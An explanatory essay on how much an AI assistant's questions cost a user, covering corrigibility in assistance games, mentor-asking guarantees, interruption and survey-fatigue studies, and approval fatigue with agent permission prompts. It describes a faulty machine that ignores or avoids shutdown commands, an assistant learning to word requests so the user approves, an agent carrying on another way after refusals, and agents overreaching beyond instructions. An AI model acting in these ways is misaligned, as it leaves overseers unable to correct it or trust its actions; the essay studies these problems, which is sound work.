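Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop learning before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of getting. He thinks any learning rule people can now write down would by then have settled on something far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether a machine could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected.

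The burden of answering questions strengthens Yudkowsky's case, because it ends the learning sooner. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that working out what you want takes time and can be psychologically taxing, so even the best arrangement between a person and a machine wouldn't extract all the person's preferences. A machine that gives proper weight to the burden on Nadia will therefore stop asking while it is still wrong about some things. That is harmless if the errors are small and she can correct them later, but the fully updated machine has no reason to let her correct them.

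*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can have the same effect. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on what the person values. In 10% of cases, its code contains a sign error that makes the −50 look like +54. So one time in twenty, it takes the risky action when that action is worth −50, whatever she tells it. She loses 2.5 on average from this error, more than the 2 she could gain at best. A shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty version has no reason to.

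If the developers hard-code obedience to the command, she can order the safe action and shut down any machine that does something else, which brings her average to 0.9. But the faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can, and then she loses again. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly matches what it expects from carrying on fails if it can gain even slightly by avoiding the button.

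*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions sufficient for a machine in an assistance game to shut down when asked. The machine knows what the person values, it is able to shut down, she asks only when she needs to, and it has all the information she has. The first condition is hardest to meet in the cases where she would most need to shut the machine down. Carey instead proposes looking for designs that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part of the system works, even if the system's beliefs about people are wrong. For Nadia's assistant, that part could be a separate program that revokes its access to her files.

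### What asking a mentor can guarantee

Some researchers have looked for safety guarantees that cover the whole period of learning. Trial and error can't provide such a guarantee if some mistakes are permanent. An agent that faces two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, can't safely find out which is which by trying them, so it needs someone to ask.

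*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that considers many models of how the world works and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. Such an agent avoids anything new, so it has a mentor (a person or a trusted program) that can act in its place. The agent hands over to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better than its own cautious plan.

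Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause a kind of event that has never happened before. This covers disasters that the designers didn't think to describe, although the mentor could still cause one. The proofs assume that the agent considers the true model of the world and the true model of the mentor among its possibilities, an assumption that fails in the fully updated case. In general, nobody could carry out the calculations. The result also doesn't limit the total number of requests, since a probability can fall to zero so slowly that the total grows without limit.

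*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first shows that unless an agent keeps asking at a steady rate, there are environments where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though its mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many groups, such that an answer about one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most groups, and each wrong guess adds a small chance of catastrophe until the total approaches certainty.

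The agent can do better if an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and if the mentor follows a policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn. The agent then learns to predict what the mentor would do, and asks the mentor whenever the present situation is too different from those in which it saw the mentor take the predicted action. Over a long enough run, its added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also do their job well, and proves that their average performance approaches the mentor's.

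The guaranteed limit on how often an agent asks falls very slowly as it makes more decisions. Over T decisions, the limit on the total number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows how many times larger T must be to halve the limit on questions per decision, ignoring a slowly growing logarithmic factor in the 2024 result.

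| Dimensions (n) | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | about 4.2 million | 4,096 |
| 10 | about 4.4 trillion | about 4.2 million |

Ten dimensions is not many for an inbox, where the sender, the subject, the deadline and the money involved might all matter. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask far less. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the total is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that data collected in advance could reduce it. Their algorithm also needs to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and they call detecting unfamiliar situations a major open problem.

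The paper counts questions separately from mistakes. It notes that the two could be combined, but that it is unclear how much a question should count relative to a mistake. That weight is the query cost. The proofs show that an agent can learn safely while its rate of asking falls towards zero, but not that a mentor would find the number of questions bearable.

### Choosing what a person should check

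The guarantees also assume that the mentor's answer is useful whenever the agent asks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a powerful AI that carries out limited orders and can question its user before and during each task. Asking works only if the AI recognizes when a situation is ambiguous, and the entry lists deciding what to ask about as one of the remaining problems.

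Such a check can fail in several ways in Nadia's office. The assistant may not flag the harmful action. If it does, Nadia may be unable to judge the action, as with a change to the accounting software that she doesn't understand. The assistant may also fail to explain why the action looked risky, much as a Go professional may struggle to explain to a beginner why a move is bad. If it learns to avoid whatever resembles the plans she has rejected, the remaining plans will include the dangerous ones she failed to recognize. It may also learn to word its requests so that she says yes.

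The number of flagged actions is a problem even if Nadia and the assistant do everything else right. Suppose that in a year the assistants in a large company flag 100,000 actions as possibly harmful, and ten of them really are. The staff have time to review only the 1,000 that look most dangerous. If each harmful action has a 90% chance of being among those 1,000, the staff will catch nine on average. At 0.05 per question, the review costs 50, and if each harmful action costs 20, it saves 180 on average. But the chance of missing at least one is about 65%, assuming the chances are independent, and more careful answers won't reduce it. Reviewing the other 99,000 would cost 4,950 and save 20 on average. Backups would be a much cheaper way to deal with a missed action. If a missed action could ruin the company, the assistants shouldn't have the power to take it.

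Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects in a discussion on the Arbital page that a system that needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. To make such decisions well, people would have to consult other AI systems, which would need human decisions too, so the demand for human effort could grow exponentially. Christiano suggests a system that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what she would say. He argues that it would fail catastrophically only if its predictions were wrong or if the version that always asks would have failed too. Yudkowsky replies that a system built to win approval might seek out the extreme proposals that a person would approve by mistake, and a perfect prediction of her answer would then include the mistake.

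## How much time and effort do questions take?

The calculations so far have treated the query cost, c, as a number the assistant already knows. Very little of it is the time a person spends typing an answer. Suppose Nadia is halfway through a budget when her assistant asks which of two suppliers should provide the toner. She has to stop, read the question, remember what went wrong with the last order, choose, reply, and then find her place in the budget again. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* uses separate terms for the cost of interrupting, which depends mostly on the moment, and the cost of asking, which depends mostly on the question.

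### Deciding whether to interrupt

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked through the decision for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help, then did nothing, asked her, or went ahead. Each option has one value if she wants the help and another if she doesn't, and the program weights the two by p and 1 − p. Here is an example with invented values:

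| | She wants a meeting scheduled | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the meeting, scheduling it is worth p, asking her first is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.5p. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 40%, ask when p is between 40% and 80%, and schedule the meeting when p is above 80%.

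If she is busy and asking is worth only 0.7, the range for asking shrinks to between 60% and 70%. At 0.65, the range disappears. As questions become more of a burden, the assistant leaves her alone more often, but it also acts without permission more often. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating, so the threshold for acting rises again.

LookOut could also reduce the burden by waiting. Horvitz's group recorded how long people spent on a message before they opened their calendar. This time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, so the program waited longer to offer help with longer messages, up to a limit. If the user ignored the offer, the program made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could set the two thresholds themselves.

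### What interruptions do to people

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, followed 24 analysts, developers and managers at a company that ran technology and accounting services for bond managers. Observers timed everything each person did for about three days, more than 700 hours in all. People spent an average of 11 minutes on a piece of work before switching, and interruptions cut short 57% of these stretches. They resumed 77% of the interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds.

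That last figure is the time until a person returned to the task, not the time needed to regain concentration. In between, people worked on an average of 2.3 other things. They also caused about half of the interruptions themselves. So a question from an assistant doesn't take up 25 minutes of Nadia's time, but returning to a task did take extra effort. One worker said that he forgot what he had been testing and sometimes ran the same test again.

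A laboratory experiment gives a cleaner measurement. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German students, to answer three batches of 12 emails as a human resources manager just back from vacation. Nobody disturbed them during one batch. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes, with questions either about staffing or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The times below exclude the interruptions, and the ratings run from 1 to 20.

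| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting. They made no more errors and were just as polite, though their messages were a little shorter in the batch with related questions. The researchers think people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this makes them more stressed. A developer who measured the harm of interruptions by how much they slowed Nadia's other work would get a negative number here, and might conclude that the assistant should interrupt her more.

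Each batch took only about 20 minutes, so the researchers couldn't say whether people would get used to the interruptions or tire over a whole day. They also found related questions no less disruptive than unrelated ones, although the office workers in the earlier study had described interruptions about their current task as helpful.

The timing of an interruption does seem to matter. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) cite earlier work by Iqbal and Bailey, who found that people took longer to resume a task, and felt worse, when they were interrupted at a time of high mental workload. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, looked for better moments by having fifteen professional programmers use an AI feature that offered to improve their code during five days of their usual work. The programmers took up 52% of the offers made just after they had committed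 a set of changes, which usually marks the end of a piece of work. They took up 31% of the offers made just after they had turned down an edit by the AI and dismissed 62%, and one programmer compared these offers to advertising.

These were offers of help rather than questions about preferences. The offers after a commit also differed in content, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Several of the researchers worked at JetBrains, which makes the product. Still, the result fits Horvitz's idea of waiting. An assistant that holds its toner question until Nadia has sent the budget will probably bother her less.

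### A budget for questions

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (October 2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested a cruder method, an interruption budget, which caps the number of optional questions an agent may ask a user in one task. Once the agent reaches the cap, it has to carry on without further answers. Exchanges that the service requires, such as verifying the user's identity, don't count toward the cap.

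The researchers also wanted to know how much trouble each question caused, so they defined a user-attention cost for a whole session:

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

The sum covers every optional question q. Each question adds one unit, plus a penalty e of up to one unit if it is hard to read and a penalty w of up to one unit if it wasn't worth asking. A language model rates each question's readability r from 0 to 20 and its value v from 0 to 10, and the penalties are e = 1 − r/20 and w = 1 − v/10. A question gets a high value score only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it.

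For instance, a clear question about a preference that only Nadia knows might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, giving a cost of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. An equally clear request to confirm the only delivery address on her account might score 1 for value, giving a cost of 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.

To check the formula against human judgment, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing the costs it had assigned. In half of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher cost as more tiring 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The value score alone matched their choices 73.6% of the time, and the number of words in the questions matched them 56.7% of the time. Pointless questions seem to be more tiring than long ones. But two people reading transcripts is weak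 evidence about what it is like to answer the questions, and the researchers chose the formula's equal weights in advance.

They then ran eight language models as customer service agents on 382 test tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another language model played the customer, who began with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked. With no cap on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session.

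| Questions allowed | Reduction in user-attention cost | Share of task reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes question budgets look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned roughly 72% of the unrestricted reward. A single question provides only about half of the reward that asking adds.

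Whether that is a good trade depends on the user. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points of reward, on a 100-point scale, for each unit of attention they took. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention is better off with the cap. This is the net-value rule applied with a measured rate of reward per unit of attention.

Softer methods did little to reduce the burden on people. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced it by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues, but this didn't reduce the burden at all. Their version judged questions by information gain, however, so the result is stronger evidence against the adaptation than against the original idea.

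The right cap on questions also varies with the model. In the telecoms tasks, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session without a cap and gained 5.5 points over asking no questions, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued a unit of attention at three points of reward, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. Setting the same cap for every assistant would therefore restrict the best questioners unnecessarily.

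A cap doesn't stop an agent from wasting its one question on something Nadia has already told it, so Zhang and colleagues added a review step. Before the agent asks a question, a second call to the same model checks it against a word-for-word record of the user's answers and a summary of what the agent has found so far. The reviewer can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it. Under the same caps, this reduced the user-attention cost by a further 13%, while reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9 points. The review removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the record and summary, it removed good and bad questions alike, and the agents did worse than agents with no review at the same cost.

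In the shopping tasks, the review wrongly treated options listed on a product page as things the customer had said she wanted, and blocked questions that the agent should have asked. Customers had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and even agents with no cap found out only 31% of them, so asking too much wasn't the main problem in these tasks.

All of these figures come from tests with simulated customers, who have no other work to return to and never lose patience. The cost formula treats a question the same whether it arrives during a quiet moment or while someone is working on a budget, so it leaves out most of what Mark and her colleagues measured. The results also change with how much the simulated customers volunteer. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Astra and a cap of one question, the review step raised reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent asked for,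 and lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the test's original instructions. Nobody knows which of these two behaviors is closer to that of real customers.

### Asking early or late

An agent that waits for a convenient moment to ask may do the wrong work in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They had up to four models attempt each of 84 tasks that were missing a piece of information. The agents couldn't ask for it. Instead, the researchers supplied it at a set point, from 10% to 90% of the number of steps that an agent with full instructions would need. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, for two of the three sets of tasks.

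| Missing information | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input data, short tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input data, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the short tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal at the start and hardly at all by the middle. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can work some of it out by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a clarification past the midpoint is worse than none, but their own code-repair results contradict this, since agents that got an answer even at the 90% point did much better than those that never got one. Many of the groups were small, with 18 to 28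 combinations of task and model in the rows above. In the third set of tasks, which simulated office work, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made little visible difference.

In a separate test on the office tasks, the researchers let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, and newer ones may time their questions better.

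Early questions about the goal are probably also the least disruptive for Nadia. She has just given the instruction, so the task is still on her mind and she has not yet returned to other work. A question about which spreadsheet to use can more safely wait for a break in her work.

### Several agents, one person

Deciding when to ask gets harder when one person supervises several agents. Suppose Nadia has a separate agent for each purchase, and one of them doesn't know the latest delivery date she would accept. It can search her old orders for the date, ask her, or continue comparing prices, which doesn't require the date. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. In each period, Nadia is available with probability a and can answer at most one question. Each search, notification, answer and period of delay has a cost.

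Their agents can keep searching after they have asked, and withdraw the question if they find the answer first. Take an agent that has finished its other work and is waiting for Nadia, who is busy. Another search is worthwhile if

q (η + w/a) > s

where q is the chance that the search succeeds, η (eta) is the cost of her answering, w is the cost of one period's delay, and s is the cost of the search. The fraction w/a appears because the agent will wait 1/a periods for her on average. If η and w are 1, a is 0.5 and s is 0.1, the agent should keep looking as long as its chance of success is above about 3.3%. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so eventually it stops.

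Wang and colleagues prove that an agent should sometimes ask its question sooner when it has other work to do. If Nadia answers while the agent is comparing prices, the agent loses no time, whereas searching for the answer would interrupt that work. In one of their examples, giving the agent one other task raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the person has to answer.

The option to withdraw a question can have the same effect. With the same numbers, it lowers the total expected cost only from 3.60 to 3.55, and again raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Without the option, an agent has to stop searching when it asks, so it searches first. Being able to withdraw the question means it loses less by asking early. This is a saving only if the costs in the model are right. If they understate the time and effort Nadia spends on an answer, she is worse off.

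Suppose several questions are waiting and Nadia answers the one with the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available and each agent needs only one search to learn whether the records contain its answer. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that the records contain its answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can answer it. The table gives the total expected cost.

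| Questions waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only two tasks, Nadia should answer A first, because delaying it does a lot of harm and B can wait. Once C joins the queue, she should answer B first. Answering A would probably leave both B and C waiting for her, but if she answers B while A's agent searches, there is a three in four chance that the search succeeds and only C is left. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score computed for each task separately must rank them the same way in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

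The researchers' alternative adds up the cost of each task alone, plus an extra cost for every pair of tasks that compete for the person's time. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. They also tested it with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, its cost averaged 11.2% less than that of a version without the extra cost for pairs. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely, but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts.

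For someone with a dozen agents, a central scheduler like this would work better than a dozen separate budgets. But the scripted person always answered correctly, and each answer took her the same effort however many she had already given. The price of a search includes computing and tool use, but not Nadia's loss of privacy.

### People who answer for a living

Some people answer AI developers' questions as a job. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used six staff annotators, paid $30 an hour, to check their automated ratings. Interruption is not the main burden for these workers, and a developer may be tempted to count only their wages as the query cost.

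The wage is a poor measure of the burden on labellers when the material harms them. Developers use human labels to teach models to recognise violent and sexual content, and people who did this labelling have reported lasting distress. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a short, clear and necessary question a cost of little more than one unit, even if answering it means reading a description of torture.

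## Do answers get worse as questions pile up?

A question takes Nadia's time, and it can also leave her too tired or impatient to answer the next one properly. Survey researchers call this respondent fatigue, the decline in the quality or completeness of answers as questioning goes on. Its signs are skipped items, "don't know" answers, identical ratings for every item in a list, and people dropping out before the end.

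The last answers in a survey may be worse only because the last questions are harder. To rule this out, researchers randomly choose who gets the same questions early and who gets them late.

### Experiments with question order

In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) interviewed some 5,600 people, most of them twice, about living standards in rural Liberia and Malawi. The interviews lasted about two and a half hours, and the researchers shuffled three blocks of questions. This moved a given question by up to about half an hour, and from these shifts they estimated the effect of asking a question a full hour later.

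When a question asked people to list things, such as money they had given to others, an extra hour of interviewing beforehand made the list 26% to 64% shorter. When the interviewer asked about each item on a fixed list, the extra hour made people 10% to 19% less likely to report an item. It also lowered reported food spending by 25%. These ranges cover only categories with a statistically significant effect. No question was moved by a full hour, so the distortion in the actual interviews was smaller.

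Rahman, Bloem and Bellemare (2025), in *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare*, found no clear evidence that answers got worse later in a survey in Bangladesh. They asked 3,931 people, nearly all of them women, about 41 kinds of household asset, either five minutes into the survey or about 70 minutes in. People who got the questions early reported 0.16 more assets, on an average of 11.6, and the total value they reported was about 9% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, although an error of 9% could matter to someone measuring poverty.

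A much shorter survey did show an effect. Chernesky, Voia and Huynh (2026), in *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, analysed a Bank of Canada questionnaire that 3,893 people completed online. Half of them got three standard questions about interest, inflation and investment risk at the start, and the other half got them near the end.

| | Liberia and Malawi | Bangladesh | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
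| Average length | 2.5 hours | 75 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Questions that moved | Spending, assets, money transfers and others | Assets | Financial knowledge |
| Result when they came later | 25% less food spending reported per extra hour | No clear effect overall | Correct answers 5 to 15 percentage points lower |

The type of question probably explains this pattern better than survey length, which can't explain why the shortest survey had a clear effect and one almost four times as long had none. People know whether they own a television even after an hour of questions, but it takes effort to recall a month of food purchases or work out how to spread investment risk. In Liberia and Malawi, too, asking later in the survey had no clear effect on the value people reported for livestock, farm tools or durable goods, so the two household studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

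The effect also depends on who is answering. When the questions came early in Bangladesh, people from households of more than four people reported assets worth about 23% more, and people with little schooling reported more items. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because Rahman and colleagues hadn't planned them. In Canada, the effect on university graduates was about half as large as on people who had only finished high school. Fatigue may therefore worsen answers most when a question is already hard for the person answering it.

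Rahman and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people need time to get used to a survey. Practice would then improve late answers, which could hide some fatigue. Nobody checked what the households in Bangladesh owned, so the study can't show whether this happened. The Canadian questions have correct answers, so the decline there is easier to interpret.

These surveys are a poor model of an ordinary day with an assistant. People answer many questions in one sitting, and their answers make little difference to them, whereas Nadia gets her questions one at a time, about tasks she wants done. The surveys are more like a long questionnaire that an assistant might give a new user. But shorter surveys can also tire people. Jeong and colleagues also shuffled questions in phone surveys of 30 to 40 minutes, with people who had already been through several rounds. When a question about a given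 food came about ten minutes later, people were roughly 8% less likely to report buying it, though most other categories showed no clear change.

Tired people seem to choose the answer that takes the least effort. In Canada, "don't know" replaced most of the lost correct answers, while wrong answers hardly increased. In the African surveys, answering "no" let people skip the follow-up questions.

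Fatigue affects ratings as well. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, studied a long survey in which people rated the tasks that make up a job. Later tasks got lower ratings, and those ratings varied less from person to person. If people who rate AI outputs tire similarly, a system that learns from their scores will undervalue whatever they saw last. Shuffling the order, as Berenbon and colleagues recommend, spreads this bias evenly across items, but it can't restore the distinctions that tired raters failed to make.

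### Approving an agent's actions

A permission prompt usually offers only two answers, allow and deny, so a tired user can't say "don't know". Allowing is easiest because the work then continues, while a refusal may bring more prompts. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests and then watched the agent carry on in another way.

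Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they see.

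Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were what the user wanted, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. Measuring attention requires a request that people should refuse, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

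The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts may have been careless from the start.

Even at face value, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs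 whatever code the script contains.

People do better when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in everyday language, and people who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 60% of the unauthorised ones.

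Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to review. This group blocked 54% of the unauthorised actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts and blocked 40% of the unauthorised actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked about an unauthorised action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything.

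Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Yan also recruited some of the third group after the random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk. They couldn't tell that they were less well protected, since all three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

Over months of use, many people stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping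 in when something goes wrong. The rates fit that explanation, but they would also fit if some users watch closely and others are tired of clicking.

A night's rest may not restore a reviewer's judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems wears down the skills people need to oversee them.

Approval fatigue also misleads a system that learns from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Suppose Nadia's assistant starts by assigning a 50% chance that she wants it to delete old drafts. She always approves deletions she wants, but because she is tired, she also approves 95% of those she doesn't want. Ten approvals in a row should raise the assistant's confidence only to about 63%, even if each is a separate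 decision. If it wrongly assumes that she would stop half of the unwanted deletions, it will be 99.9% sure that she wants the drafts deleted.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than Anthropic's employees wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Software can do much of the work of spotting dangerous commands, but it can still be wrong about what Nadia wants, and may need to ask her.

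### What a mistaken answer costs

The assistant was 90% sure that Nadia wanted the files in the old project folder deleted. A correct deletion was worth 1, a wrong one −20, and keeping the files 0. Asking her was therefore worth 0.9, assuming her answer was certain to be right.

Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Nine times out of ten she wants the files deleted, and she correctly says yes with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.9 × (1 − e). One time in ten she wants to keep them, and she says yes by mistake with probability e, which contributes 0.1 × e × (−20). The question is therefore worth

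0.9 (1 − e) − 2e = 0.9 − 2.9e

The damage is much smaller if she says "don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, because the assistant then keeps the files.

| Share of answers affected | Worth if those answers are wrong | Worth if they are "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.63 |

If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 29%. Above 31%, the assistant should keep the files even if she says yes, so her answer makes no difference. A "don't know" option would therefore make prompts safer if tired people used it instead of guessing, as most seem to have done in the Canadian survey.

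Approval fatigue mostly leads people to approve things they don't want. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. If Nadia approved unwanted deletions at that rate, along with every deletion she wanted, an assistant that followed her answers would lose 0.82 on average. It would do better to keep the files without asking.

Her approval adds little even when the assistant is more confident. At 99% confidence, deleting without asking is worth 0.79, and a perfect answer from her would add 0.2. If she catches 17% of the mistakes, as the testers did early in their sessions, her answer adds 0.034, and if she catches 5%, it adds 0.01. Both gains are less than the query cost of 0.05. A recycle bin that cut the loss from a wrong deletion from 20 to 1 would add 0.19 without needing her attention.

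Because of these errors, each question also makes later ones less useful. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that each question Nadia answers raises her error rate on later ones by half a percentage point. One trivial question about toner then lowers the value of each later question like the one about the folder by 0.0145. If ten of those follow, the loss totals 0.145, almost three times the query cost of 0.05 that the assistant counted when it decided to ask. An interruption budget limits this damage only if the assistant uses it for questions that matter.

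Jeong and colleagues recommend that surveys put the most important questions first and suggest a short break before any important ones that have to come late. Nadia's assistant can do this when it sets up a task, but in the morning it can't predict which decisions will come up that afternoon. It can still leave out minor questions, such as the one about toner.

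## What does it cost to watch or simulate people instead of asking them?

Instead of asking Nadia about toner, her assistant can look up which supplier she chose the last ten times. But the assistant needs records of her life to do this, and the records may not show what she wants. A developer can also build a model of Nadia and ask the model the questions instead.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

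In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer looks for the reward function that best predicts a person's recorded behaviour (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). To allow for unpredictable choices, many methods assume that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the option's value to her.

Suppose Nadia has two cycle routes to work, a hilly one and a flat one that takes four minutes longer. Her other trips show that each extra minute lowers a route's value to her by 0.25 units. If she takes the flat route 88% of the time, the e^v rule implies that it is worth 2 units more to her than the hilly one. The four extra minutes lower its value by 1 unit, so avoiding the hill must be worth 3 units, or 12 minutes of riding. The assistant can learn this without asking her about hills, and can then suggest routes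 in a city where she has never cycled.

Economists use closely related methods to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The economists used car owners' behaviour under that tax to infer what they wanted, then calculated how they would respond to a lower tax, so nobody had to live through a trial.

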